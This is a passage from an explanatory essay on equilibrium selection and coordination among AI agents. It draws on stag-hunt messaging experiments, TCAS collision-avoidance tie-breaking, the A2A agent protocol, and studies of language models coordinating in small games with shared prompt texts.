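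Both positions are consistent, since each depends on what the players expect of each other. Charness therefore tested them on 252 people in Barcelona, mostly undergraduates. In the main experiment, one player in each pair ticked a box on a paper form to say which action they intended, and then both players chose. Each person played ten rounds, with partners drawn at random from a group of six.

Each player got 90 points if both played Stag and 70 if both played Hare. If one played Hare and the other Stag, the Hare player got 80 and the Stag player got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version. The version with 0 is the stag hunt with payoffs of 9, 8, 7 and 0, multiplied by ten. In some other sessions, players could not send messages. In others, the sender had to record a move before writing the message, and the receiver knew this.

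| | Messages announcing Stag | Both played Stag | Both played Hare | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | – | 16% | 47% | 37% |
| Message first, then move | 95% | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Move first, then message | 82% | 38% | 44% | 18% |

A free and unenforceable message raised the share of pairs reaching the better equilibrium from about one in six to more than five in six. It worked equally well in the riskiest version, where the share rose from 17 to 86 per cent. The results also supported Farrell's point about order. When senders moved before sending their message, two of the six groups played Stag almost throughout, two soon settled on Hare, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. With so few groups, Charness's strictest statistical test could not distinguish this treatment from having no messages.

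Honesty alone doesn't explain the success. In a prisoner's dilemma, where a player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, 71 of 90 senders announced in writing that they would cooperate, but only 7 of them did. Receivers mostly didn't believe these messages.

Two-way messages have a more mixed record. When Clark and colleagues had both players in a stag hunt send simultaneous messages, players announced Stag 81 per cent of the time but played it only 42 per cent of the time. Even after both had announced Stag, only half the choices were Stag. In a second game, Hare paid the same whatever the partner did, so a player who intended to play Hare had no reason to announce Stag. After both players announced Stag in that game, 96 per cent of choices were Stag. This contrast is good evidence for Aumann's argument. But when Charness used the first game's payoffs with one-way messages on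 paper, both players chose Stag in 101 of 120 pairs. He suggests several possible reasons, including the difficulty of interpreting simultaneous messages and differences between the participants, but reaches no firm conclusion.

Developers can decide whether agents choose their moves before or after exchanging messages. A protocol could require agents to choose only after the exchange and then to play what they announced. However, a partner usually can't inspect an agent's code to check that it follows these rules, and the Barcelona results depend on what students expected of other students. Two programs have such expectations only if their training or their developers supply them.

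### How two aircraft decide which one climbs

Airliners combine messages with a fixed rule to avoid collisions. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, has been required since 30 December 1993 on airliners with more than 30 passenger seats in US airspace, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009). It works independently of air traffic control. When two aircraft are on course to collide, one should climb and the other descend. Which one climbs often matters little, but if both climb or both descend, they may still collide.

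The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains the procedure in its booklet on Version 7.1. Each aircraft's equipment repeatedly queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and divides their distance by the closing speed to estimate how soon they will be closest. At altitudes between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, the equipment tells the pilots to climb or descend about 25 seconds before that moment. Two aircraft closing at 720 knots are then 5 nautical miles apart.

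Before it selects a direction, the equipment follows a simple procedure:

1. If the other aircraft has already sent its intended direction, select the opposite one.
2. If no such message has arrived, select a direction from the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, as if the other had no TCAS.
3. If both aircraft turn out to have selected the same direction, the one with the higher Mode S address reverses. (The Mode S address is a code that identifies the aircraft's transponder.)

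Suppose one aircraft has the address 100 and another 200. If aircraft 200 detects the danger first and selects "climb", it sends a message that restricts aircraft 100 to descending. The addresses matter only if both aircraft select "climb" before either has received the other's message, in which case aircraft 200 switches to "descend". In most encounters the two detect each other at slightly different times, so the first message determines which one climbs. Each aircraft repeats its message once a second while the instruction to its pilots lasts.

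Newer versions add exceptions. From Version 7.0 on, for example, an aircraft can sometimes override a choice that would make the two flight paths cross in altitude. If the situation changes, the aircraft with the lower address can reverse its direction once, and the other follows. The aircraft that follows can have any version of TCAS, so airlines could introduce this improvement gradually. Compatibility between versions will remain important because ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, which took effect in November 2022, added provisions for ACAS X, a newer family of systems.

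Aumann's objection doesn't apply here, because an aircraft that is about to climb is safer if the other descends, so both benefit from sending true messages. The equipment also needs only a simple selection rule. The addresses are arbitrary labels, but both sides know them and no two aircraft in an encounter should share one, which is enough to break the symmetry. Safety studies that the FAA describes put the number of near mid-air collisions with TCAS at less than 10 per cent of the number without it, although the system also causes a few.

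### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The aircraft's collision avoidance systems (TCAS) had selected compatible directions, with the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. But an air traffic controller had told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they followed the controller. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The FAA notes that pilots had also manoeuvred against their TCAS instruction in a near-collision in Japan the year before.

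The messages could not prevent this, because they reported what the equipment had selected, not what the pilots would do. The Boeing's crew followed the protocol, which put them in the path of an aircraft that was not following it.

Under FAA guidance, pilots should now follow TCAS if it contradicts the controller, and controllers should not contradict a TCAS instruction once a crew has reported it. TCAS version 7.1 can also detect when two aircraft are climbing or descending together because one is not following its instruction, and reverse the instruction to the other.

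That second change was difficult partly because of the tie-breaking rule. EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) found that an earlier proposal could improve only half the cases of one reversal problem, because the aircraft with the lower address controls the joint choice of directions. A fixed priority between agents is harmless while both comply, but otherwise it can give control to the wrong one. AI agents could also receive conflicting instructions, as happened at Überlingen, with one coming from a protocol and the other from their user. A standard would have to state which takes precedence.

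### Message standards for AI agents

The leading standard for messages between AI agents is probably Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025. Its first stable version came out in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A and that IBM merged its own Agent Communication Protocol into it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), also widely used, mainly connects agents to tools and data.

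The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without sharing their internal plans. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the standard to four objects. An agent card describes what an agent can do and how to reach it. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a status. Messages carry text, files or data, and an artifact is whatever the task produces. The operations in the specification's overview send messages; look up, list or cancel tasks; and fetch agent cards. None of these is a way to choose between two equally good plans. Agents can use A2A to send "I will pull lever 4", but they apparently have to decide for themselves what to do if the reply is "I will pull lever 7".

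The standard does settle who speaks first within a task. One agent, the client, asks another, the server, to do something, and the server can do it, reject it or ask for more information. This resembles the one-way messages in Charness's main experiment. Fixing who speaks first helps less when two agents delegate to each other at once. Suppose two coding agents prefer different names for the same function, and each asks the other to switch. Each request is a separate task with its own status, and neither status determines which name the program will use.

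A2A does contain a small selection rule, but only for choosing how agents connect. An agent may offer up to three interfaces, which the standard requires to be functionally equivalent, so choosing among them is a lever game with equal payoffs. The server lists its interfaces in order of preference, and the client takes the first one it can use. If the server lists gRPC, JSON-RPC and HTTP in that order, and the client supports only the last two, they connect through JSON-RPC. If a client doesn't state its version of A2A, the server assumes version 0.3 by default.

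Developers could extend this approach to plans. A2A allows extensions, so an agent card could declare which selection rule and version an agent uses. This would help meet the requirement that each agent know which rule the others use. The declaration would still be cheap talk, since an agent can declare a rule and not follow it. A2A supports signed agent cards, but a signature only proves who issued the card.

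### Language models solving a maze together

Language models can also talk without any fixed format. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 32 models do this. Two agents received copies of the same six-by-six maze, each with about half the squares hidden, so that the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents could write whatever they liked for up to 50 turns, but they had to agree on every move. Another model then extracted the route from the conversation.

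The score was the share of the shortest route that the agents covered. If the shortest route had 8 steps and they stopped 2 steps from the goal, they scored (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. Each model also solved mazes alone with both half-maps. Almost every model did reliably worse with a copy of itself than alone, even though the two copies together had the same information.

A small difference in notation can cause a failure. In one case, two copies of Grok-3 described squares by coordinates, but one wrote the row first while the other assumed that the column came first. The start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same squares in either order, so the agents' agreement about them hid the misunderstanding.

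The first message had a large effect. When OpenAI's o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, they scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. In one opening message, o3 defined a coordinate system, gave its starting position, asked for the missing squares and proposed what to do next. GPT-4.1-mini explained only the symbols on the map. When GPT-4.1-mini spoke first, o3 partly copied its looser style instead of correcting it.

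Davidson and colleagues then let o3 write only the opening message before a second copy of the weaker model replaced it. This alone improved the result substantially, although o3 had seen only half the maze and could not have planned the whole route. Bringing o3 in after two weak models had talked for several turns helped less. The first speaker's way of describing the maze seems to become a convention that later speakers follow, whether it helps or hurts.

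The maze tests more than equilibrium selection, because the agents also have to pass on information and plan a route. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, pairs of identical models had 40 per cent lower odds of any disagreement than mixed pairs, which suggests that agents from different developers need more help coordinating than copies of one model.

Davidson and colleagues doubt that fixed protocols can solve the problem, because nobody can write one for every situation or force it on agents that belong to different parties. This is a fair objection to a standard that tries to script whole conversations, but it has less force against a short list of defaults, such as "row first, counting from the top left", which agents can override by saying so. Such a default would have prevented the failure with Grok-3 if both copies had used it.

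### Delay, lost messages and defaults

Exchanging messages takes time. TCAS is designed for closing speeds of up to 1,200 knots, at which two aircraft get a third of a nautical mile closer during a one-second exchange. With language models, the work also grows with the length of the conversation, because a model has to read everything so far before each reply. If messages average 200 tokens (word fragments), a model in a 50-turn conversation reads an average of about 4,900 tokens of dialogue per turn. Such delays may be acceptable for two agents repairing a program, but not for two vehicles at a junction.

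Messages can also get lost. Suppose an agent in the stag hunt announces Stag, and its partner will play Stag if the message arrives and Hare otherwise. If messages arrive 85 per cent of the time, the sender expects 7.65 from Stag and 7.85 from Hare, so it should play Hare despite its announcement. An acknowledgement doesn't help if the sender plays Stag only after receiving it. The partner then can't be sure that the acknowledgement arrived, and 85 per cent is below the 87.5 per cent it needs to play Stag. If the partner waits for a further acknowledgement, the sender can't be sure that one arrived either.

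Repeating the message works better. If the sender sends it three times and losses are independent, at least one copy arrives 99.7 per cent of the time, and both agents can play Stag. The receiver then has to recognise duplicates, or it might treat a repeated proposal as a new one. Ghumare also advises checking for duplicates in A2A's automatic notifications.

Manipulation is a danger only when the agents' interests differ. A Hare player that falsely announces Stag gains 1 if its partner believes it, while the partner gets 0 instead of 7. An agent can also abuse tie-breaking numbers, winning every clash of proposals by always sending the highest possible number instead of a random one. In aviation, authorities assign the addresses, so an airline can't simply pick a favourable one. AI agents would need an equally neutral source of identifiers wherever the winner of a tie gets a better outcome.

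Because messages can fail to arrive, agents need a default action for when they receive none. The default in TCAS is particularly robust because aircraft without TCAS follow the same procedure. In the lever game, suppose the default is the tenth lever, which has a payoff of 0.9. An agent that announces lever 4 and pulls it gets 1 if the message arrives and 0 if it doesn't, so announcing is worthwhile only if more than 90 per cent of messages arrive. If the agents instead share an ordered list that starts with lever 1, the sender can announce lever 1, and the partner will pull it whether or not it receives the message. The agents then need to communicate only about exceptions, such as when one of them cannot see lever 1.

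## Language-model agents from different developers

A language-model agent can follow instructions in ordinary prose, so developers could give their agents a shared paragraph of coordination principles instead of an algorithm or a message format. In the closest test of this idea on current systems, Hayler and colleagues measured how well agents coordinate without a shared text, and then added one to the prompt.

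### Text agents, code agents and nine small games

A text agent reads the game's description, its own role and the history of play, then replies with an action. A code agent reads only the game's description and writes a program for both players before the game starts. Hayler and colleagues treat each program as analogous to a training run, because the same model can write incompatible programs on different occasions.

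In self-play, a text agent played with a second copy of the same model, while for code agents the two halves of one program played together. Code agents also took a test that paired halves of two programs the same model had written separately. In cross-play between companies, the halves came from different companies' models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the score was averaged over both role assignments. The other code agents used xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The prompts explained the evaluation and asked for good results with independently built partners.

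The nine games are small, so that a failure is easy to trace to its cause:

- In Cat and Dog, one agent sees an animal and can signal to the other with a light.
- Ad-Hoc Conventions repeats this for ten rounds with coloured levers and shapes instead of animals and a light, so the agents can settle on a code as they play.
- A harder version hides which button produces which shape.
- In Tiny Hanabi, each agent holds one of two cards, and the first agent's action (A, B or C) can tell the second which card it has. Only one plan always earns the maximum of 10.
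- In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, two incompatible plans earn 10, and both agents can play B for a safe 8.
- In Brittle Bridge, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row.
- In Narrow Tunnel, two agents swap ends of a tunnel with one tile that holds only one of them.
- Matrix Game is a table of 11 rows and 11 columns with several equally good cells.
- In Permuted Levers, five levers pay the same, and each agent sees them in its own random numbering for ten rounds.

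Text agents are slow and expensive to test because every move needs a new reply from the model. Only the self-play tests covered all nine games, using Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2. Text agents from different companies played together in Cat and Dog and two other card games.

### The cat, the dog and the light

In Cat and Dog, Alice and Bob share all points. Alice sees the animal and moves first. She can end the game for 1 point, remove the wall so that Bob also sees the animal, which loses 5 points, or turn the light on or leave it off, which doesn't change the score. Bob can then stop for 0.5 points or guess the animal, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. If Alice removes the wall, Bob can be sure of guessing correctly, and they score −5 + 10 = 5 points.

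If Alice signals, and Bob guesses and reads the light as she intended with probability q, the expected payoff is

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10.

This is more than 5 only if q is above 3/4. The payoffs favour neither code, so with an unknown partner q is about 1/2 and a signal is worth about 0. Bob should guess from the light only if he thinks the probability that his reading is right is above 0.525. Other-play would remove the wall, for the same reason that it pulls the tenth lever in the lever game.

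In the failed episode where Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 took opposite codes to be natural, Gemini played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. In its reasoning trace, Gemini considered the safe option but rejected it because a rational partner would probably aim for 10. GPT-5.2 did not consider stopping for 0.5. But Gemini's code was consistent, so two copies of Gemini 3 Pro coordinated well.

Most models did not have a usable code. When Hayler and colleagues put each model in the same position 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob could not learn the animal from the light. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about three times in four. The small models Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think almost always removed it, and when playing Bob, they stopped instead of guessing from the light.

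More reasoning helped some models but not others. The table shows how often three newer models removed the wall at each reasoning-effort setting.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that when the smaller models reasoned longer, they were more likely to imagine a shared convention and assume that their partner would follow it.

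A Hanabi study by Ramesh and colleagues, which Hayler and colleagues cite, provides some contrary evidence. Cross-play scores between different models rose with model strength, and the strongest agents averaged about 15 of 25 points with help from software that made deductions for them. Hanabi also rewards planning and memory, so a stronger model may score higher without being any better at choosing between equally good conventions.

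An update can also change an agent's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend. Gemini 3 Pro consistently signalled, but in a later test Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 as Alice with every partner, which means it removed the wall each time. That test had only five games per pairing, but a developer who had learned to read Gemini 3 Pro's light would have found that knowledge useless with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

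### Failures with copies and with strangers

Hayler and colleagues judged that Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 failed too often in seven of the nine games, all except Narrow Tunnel and Permuted Levers. They counted a play of a game as a failure if the shared score was at or below a threshold, such as 0 in Cat and Dog. Failure rates in the seven games ranged from 4 to 53 per cent.

The standard behind this result is strict, since a rate of 4 per cent in Ad-Hoc Conventions means 2 failures in 50 games. The text agents were playing with copies of themselves, so the result does not directly measure how well agents from different companies coordinate. It does show that using the same model on both sides is not enough to ensure coordination.

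The code agents give better evidence about different companies. In Cat and Dog, the two halves of one program averaged 9.75 points. Halves of separate programs from the same model averaged 2.41, and halves of programs from different companies' models averaged −0.51. Separately written programs from Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.5 with each other, so they usually chose opposite codes. Gemini 3 Pro always scored 10 with itself but averaged −1.63 with the others.

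In Ad-Hoc Conventions, single programs averaged 96 out of 100, while cross-company pairs averaged 25, half of what they would have earned by playing safe in all ten rounds. The three most common strategies were incompatible. Grok matched shapes to colours in the order the prompt listed them, so a square meant blue. Gemini sorted both lists alphabetically, so a circle meant blue. DeepSeek revealed the first answer and then used a square for "same as last time" and a circle for "changed".

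Hayler and colleagues based Narrow Tunnel, the game closest to traffic, on a video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to give way to the other. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the agent travelling right gives way, and GPT-5.2 wrote one in which the agent travelling right goes first. Both rules are sensible and use something both agents can see. But if Claude's agent travels right and GPT's travels left, both wait. If they swap directions, both try to enter the narrow tile and neither moves.

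### When the wording becomes part of the game

A selection rule that uses only payoffs gives the same answer however the game is worded, but language models also respond to the wording. Hayler and colleagues found that, with the payoffs unchanged, replacing "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light made GPT models more cautious and made Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think remove the wall less often. Translating the description into German made Qwen3-14B end the game early even more often.

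Code agents mostly looked for an order in the words. Many put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so they used "light on" for the cat. Others read "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so they used "light off" for the cat. Alphabetical order also puts "off" before "on", so the first group was following the order in which English speakers usually say the words.

Translation makes this worse in a way that is hard to foresee. In English, alphabetical order pairs the dog with "on". In German, *Hund* comes before *Katze*, so the animals switch order. "Off" is *aus*, but "on" can be *an* or *ein*. If the agent using German chooses *an*, the light settings switch order too, so the dog is still paired with "on" and the agents agree by luck. If it chooses *ein*, the settings keep their order, so the dog is paired with "off" and the agents disagree.

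The wording of a game can still help agents coordinate. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the payoffs don't distinguish between the two best plans, and traditional methods for zero-shot coordination settle for a safe payoff of 8. The code agents instead matched alphabetical order to numerical order, using A for card 1 and C for card 2. Pairs of agents from different companies averaged 9.53.

In the original Tiny Hanabi, cross-company pairs averaged only 6.48, less than the 8 they would have earned by always playing B. This version should be easier because the payoffs single out one best plan, but that plan uses A for card 2 and C for card 1, which reverses the obvious order. Some programs followed the payoffs and others followed the order.

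Hayler and colleagues built another game to isolate this conflict. One lever pays 1.01, slightly more than the others, and a different lever carries a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that reliably chose the best-paying option in this game and a related one. The others switched between choosing the best-paying option and choosing the one that stood out. Either principle would have worked if all the models had used it. The fixed orderings described earlier avoid the problem by comparing payoffs first and using names only to break ties. Developers could put the same ranking into a prompt.

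Text agents were better than code agents at using meaning. In the Hint-Guess game, one agent shows a card from its hand to tell the other which card to pick. Text agents usually did this as people do, for example by showing an identical card, and they matched the average human score of 0.75. Code agents did badly because they sorted the cards and matched them by position, which text agents sometimes did too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 once showed 1C to indicate 1C, but Grok 4.1 Fast noted that 1C was second in its partner's sorted hand and picked the second card in its own.

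Text agents had a similar misunderstanding in a small version of Hanabi. Gemini 3 Pro gave GPT-5.2 a hint that pointed to two cards, one playable and one useless. GPT-5.2 assumed that a partner hints only at playable cards, a convention among experienced human players. It played the useless card and lost the game's only life, for a final score of 0.

Language models have an advantage when one plan is clearly best. In one such game, Alice sees whether Bob's lever will release a trampoline or a tiger, and Bob sees only whether she jumps. The best plan is for Alice to jump only if the lever will release the trampoline, and for Bob to pull it when she jumps. Common training algorithms usually get stuck in an equilibrium where she never jumps and he never pulls the lever. Several language models found the best plan by thinking through both roles.

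### Other tests of focal points in language models

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, co-written by Sarit Kraus three decades after her first work on focal points for robots, gives a more optimistic view of models' ability to coordinate. It compared more than 20 models with people who had answered 14 questions in Amsterdam and 14 in Nottingham. In a typical question, participants try to choose the same item as an unknown partner from a list of five. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen participants give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. With five options, random choice scores about 1 and perfect agreement scores 5.

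When asked to coordinate, people scored 1.85 in Amsterdam and 2.18 in Nottingham. Llama models scored 2.24 and 2.50 among themselves, and Qwen models 1.92 and 2.14. But when the study pooled Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's open models, people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions. The answers that stand out seem to differ between model families, which fits the gap that Hayler and colleagues found between copies of the same model and different models.

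People and models answered individual questions differently. When asked to match a partner's choice from five times of the week, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models mostly split between two answers. From the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000, but many models chose 1979, the only prime number. From Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever came first. The study shuffled the lists, so the first option varied.

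More reasoning did not help here either. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B wrote longer and longer justifications and then often took the first option anyway.

Models from different companies can also disagree about whether anything stands out. In a separate test using the records of 65 missing hikers, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each classified whether each hiker was found near a prominent feature, such as a trail junction or a shoreline. GPT-5.5 counted 36 such cases and Gemini 19, so they disagreed about at least 17. The two models may use different thresholds, but agents that must decide when to rely on a focal point need the same threshold.

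Telling a model about its partner has mixed effects. Hayler and colleagues told text agents in Cat and Dog that they were playing with an identical copy of themselves. An agent with a stable sense of what is natural could then have signalled safely and earned 10, but GPT-5.2 nearly always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw. The share of games in which it removed the wall fell from about 75 to 5 per cent.

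*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models the same information in one-round games without messages and got better results. Scores run from 0 for the worst equilibrium that treats the players alike to 1 for the best joint outcome. For example, if two agents each get 1 for matching on either of two actions, random choice earns 0.5 on average and scores 0, so matching three quarters of the time scores 0.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four of them.

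The type of game probably explains much of the difference. A stag hunt has one best outcome, and two copies reach it if both aim for it. Cat and Dog has two equally good codes, and both copies have to pick the same one. Sinishaw and colleagues also found that being alike is a disadvantage in games that reward choosing different actions. Several small open models scored below −0.5 in these games, close to the worst possible result, because both copies made the same choice.

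Larger models were not reliably better in these tests, which agrees with Hayler and colleagues. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did not consistently beat the 1-billion-parameter version. Larger groups were harder for most of the models tested in teams. Two open models, Gemma 4 e4B and DeepSeek-R1 14B, did well in several team games with two actions per agent. But with three actions per agent, nearly every model scored below 0 in nearly every type of game. The two strongest models were not tested in teams because of the cost.

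*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models from different providers and generations on a set of games that includes six coordination games, among them two stag hunts and a focal-point task. Overall, it finds that models behave more alike when competing than when cooperating, so a developer can predict an unknown model's behavior better when it is an opponent than when it is a partner.

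### Coordination-friendly definitions

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers share a coordination-friendly definition, a short text of general coordination principles for their agents' prompts. They modelled it on the shared learning rule in other-play. Under their hand-written version, the agent should avoid any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. It can test for this by checking whether a different but equivalent code could replace the one in use and, if the players are symmetric, whether they could swap roles.

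In Cat and Dog, both codes fail the first test, so the agent should remove the wall. Language-model agents from all the companies tested consistently removed it when given the text. In the later test with newer models, each cross-company pairing earned exactly 5 with the text, compared with an average of about 2.9 without it.

A simple alternative is to show agents examples of good coordination in other games. With three examples in the prompt, the same cross-company pairings averaged about 4.8, nearly as much as with the text, but individual pairings ranged from −1 to 7. Each pairing played only five games, so these averages are rough.

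The next table gives the results for text agents in self-play, first without the text and then with it. Scores are not comparable between games.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast, failures | Grok 4.1 Fast, average score | GPT-5.2, failures | GPT-5.2, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% → 0% | −0.75 → 5.00 | 9% → 0% | 4.50 → 5.00 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 4% → 0% | 95.8 → 50.0 | 16% → 0% | 82.7 → 50.0 |
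| Ad-Hoc Conventions, hidden buttons | 8% → 4% | 82.0 → 49.6 | 14% → 2% | 77.0 → 49.9 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% → 5% | 7.38 → 8.22 | 10% → 18% | 8.92 → 7.64 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 21% → 3% | 7.80 → 7.78 | 20% → 13% | 7.88 → 7.20 |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% → 30% | −149.7 → −15.9 | 10% → 10% | −13.0 → −13.7 |
| Narrow Tunnel | 0% → 0% | −5.6 → −5.9 | 2% → 2% | −8.9 → −8.4 |
| Matrix Game | 34% → 3% | 0.62 → 0.97 | 22% → 16% | 0.78 → 0.84 |
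| Permuted Levers | 2% → 2% | 6.1 → 6.3 | 2% → 2% | 7.2 → 6.9 |

Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in six of the nine games, but its average score rose in only three of those six. GPT-5.2 failed less often in five games and scored higher on average in only two of them. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, the agents stopped signalling and played safe in every round. That earns 50 points, just above the failure threshold of 49.5, so the agents recorded no failures but gave up between 33 and 46 points per game.

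They gave up more than they needed to, since ten rounds let agents learn a code from their early results. In the version with hidden buttons, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a program in which Bob stops in the first round, taking 0.5 points, then sees which lever was correct and so learns what the signal meant. This earns 90.5 points. The text ruled out such plans because a code that two agents have just established is still arbitrary. Hayler and colleagues admit this drawback but prefer agents that coordinate too little to agents that rely on fragile conventions. That preference is reasonable where a failure means a crash, but less so where agents work together for hours and early mistakes do little harm.

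Brittle Bridge poses a different problem because one agent has to cross first, and the choice of which one is arbitrary. With the text in their prompts, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast often waited for each other. They failed twice as often as they did without the text, but their average score improved because the bridge collapsed less often, and a collapse costs 1,000 points.

The text helped code agents much less. In cross-play between companies, their average score in Cat and Dog rose from −0.51 to 4.46, and they more consistently chose the lever worth 1.01. Elsewhere the text did not close the gap between self-play and cross-play. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed it lowered the cross-company average from 9.53 to 7.10. This is below the safe plan's score of 8, probably because some programs switched to that plan while others kept signalling.

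Hayler and colleagues also had software search for a better text. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs for Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge, and a critic model revised them to fit a candidate text. The search scored each candidate by how well the revised programs worked with each other. GPT-5.4 proposed changes, such as adding, removing or rewording a sentence, and the search kept the candidates that no other candidate matched or beat in both games. After 20 rounds, the winner was a single sentence instructing agents to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible readings of the situation, and to avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason.

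This sentence is about two-thirds shorter than the hand-written text and worked better for Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent, although the search had used only code agents. It also modestly improved cross-play between agents from different companies. Neither text improved the text agents' scores in the small version of Hanabi.

### A text compared with a selection rule

A universal selection rule selects one equilibrium, while a coordination-friendly definition only rules out some actions. That is enough in the lever game, where the nine levers that pay 1 are interchangeable, so an agent that follows the hand-written text should pull the tenth for 0.9, as it would under other-play. If all ten levers pay 1, the text rules out every lever. In the stag hunt, the text rules out neither action, because no relabelling turns Stag into Hare. The machine-discovered sentence seems to favour Hare, which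 pays at least 7 whatever the partner does, but another reader could interpret it differently.

The main weakness of the hand-written text is that it asks the agent to judge whether a convention is arbitrary or essential, and two models can judge differently. A selection rule has this problem only if developers implement it differently, which they can check with test games. A text has no reference implementation to check against, and a model update can change how an agent interprets it.

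On the other hand, a text doesn't need a payoff table, a list of equilibria or an agreed notation for the game. It can also work when only one agent has it. If Alice removes the wall, she and Bob get 5 whether or not Bob's developer knows of the text, as long as Bob names the animal he sees. By contrast, an agent that plays Stag because of the 1988 rule gets nothing if its partner plays Hare. Developers could therefore adopt such a text one at a time in games with a safe option. However, the result in Tiny Hanabi Fixed suggests that partial adoption can hurt where agents already share a habit.

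Developers could try to combine the two by adding a tie-breaking rule to the text. A prompt in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* used a similar rule. It instructed models to look for the only option with a special property and ranked four kinds of property: unique options first, then extreme ones, then central ones, and last the only option that lacks some feature. On the Nottingham questions, this lowered the Llama models' score from 2.50 to 2.05 and the Qwen models' from 2.14 to 1.77. The ranking doesn't define which features count, so more than one option can be unique. Among the five years, 1979 is the only prime and 2000 is the only one that starts with a 2.

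Another prompt told the models that they and their partner were both from Nottingham, and raised the scores to 2.66 and 2.31. On the question about times of the week, nearly all the models then chose Saturday night, for a score of 4.74. The prompt worked because the models already had similar ideas about what people in Nottingham do at weekends. It didn't help with the list that included Florida and Ontario. On that list, advice to pick the option most unlike the others led the models to choose Ontario, the only place outside the United States, so they agreed with each other but not with the people who had chosen Florida.

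A tie-breaking sentence for agents would have to be more exact, for example "pair the signals with the options in the order the game description lists them". Hayler and colleagues did not test such a sentence. This one would have made Grok's and Gemini's programs in Ad-Hoc Conventions compatible, since they differed only in whether they sorted the lists. But it would work only if both agents received the lists in the same order.

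## When developers want different equilibria

Developers can easily accept a shared text or tie-breaking rule when their agents earn the same whichever equilibrium they play. In Cat and Dog, no developer cares whether "on" means cat or dog. Developers have much more reason to disagree when each equilibrium favours a different developer.

Suppose two agents each choose A or B. Each cell gives the first developer's payoff, then the second's.

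| | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| First agent plays A | 10, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First agent plays B | 0, 0 | 3, 4 |

Matching on A and matching on B are both equilibria, and neither is better for both developers. The Harsanyi–Selten rule therefore uses risk dominance, which compares the products of what the agents lose by deviating alone. The product is 10 × 1 = 10 for A and 3 × 4 = 12 for B, so the rule selects B. A rule that maximises the total payoff compares 11 with 7 and selects A. The first developer prefers the total-payoff rule and the second prefers the Harsanyi–Selten rule. If each builds in the rule it prefers, the first agent plays A, the second plays B, and both get 0, even though both agents applied their rules correctly.

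The developers can't settle this by applying a rule to the choice of rule. If both adopt the total-payoff rule, they get 10 and 1. If both adopt the Harsanyi–Selten rule, they get 3 and 4, and if they adopt different rules, they get nothing. These are the same payoffs as in the original game, so each rule selects itself. The two versions of Harsanyi's theory raised a similar problem in the stag hunt, but there both developers preferred the same version.

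Randomising doesn't help either, because the developers' average payoffs in the game's mixed equilibrium are about 2.3 and 0.8, and each would do better even under the rule it likes less. Both want to agree on a rule, but each wants the other to accept the one it prefers.

### Deployment as a game between developers

*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) treats the choice of which agent to deploy as a move in a game between developers. In its simplified model, all developers deploy their learning algorithms at the same time, the agents act for them from then on, and each developer's payoff is its long-run reward. Clifton assumes that every agent pursues exactly what its developer values, which separates coordination from the problem of building such an agent. Ideally, the agents would maximise some measure of welfare that all the developers accept,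 and no developer would gain by deploying a different agent.

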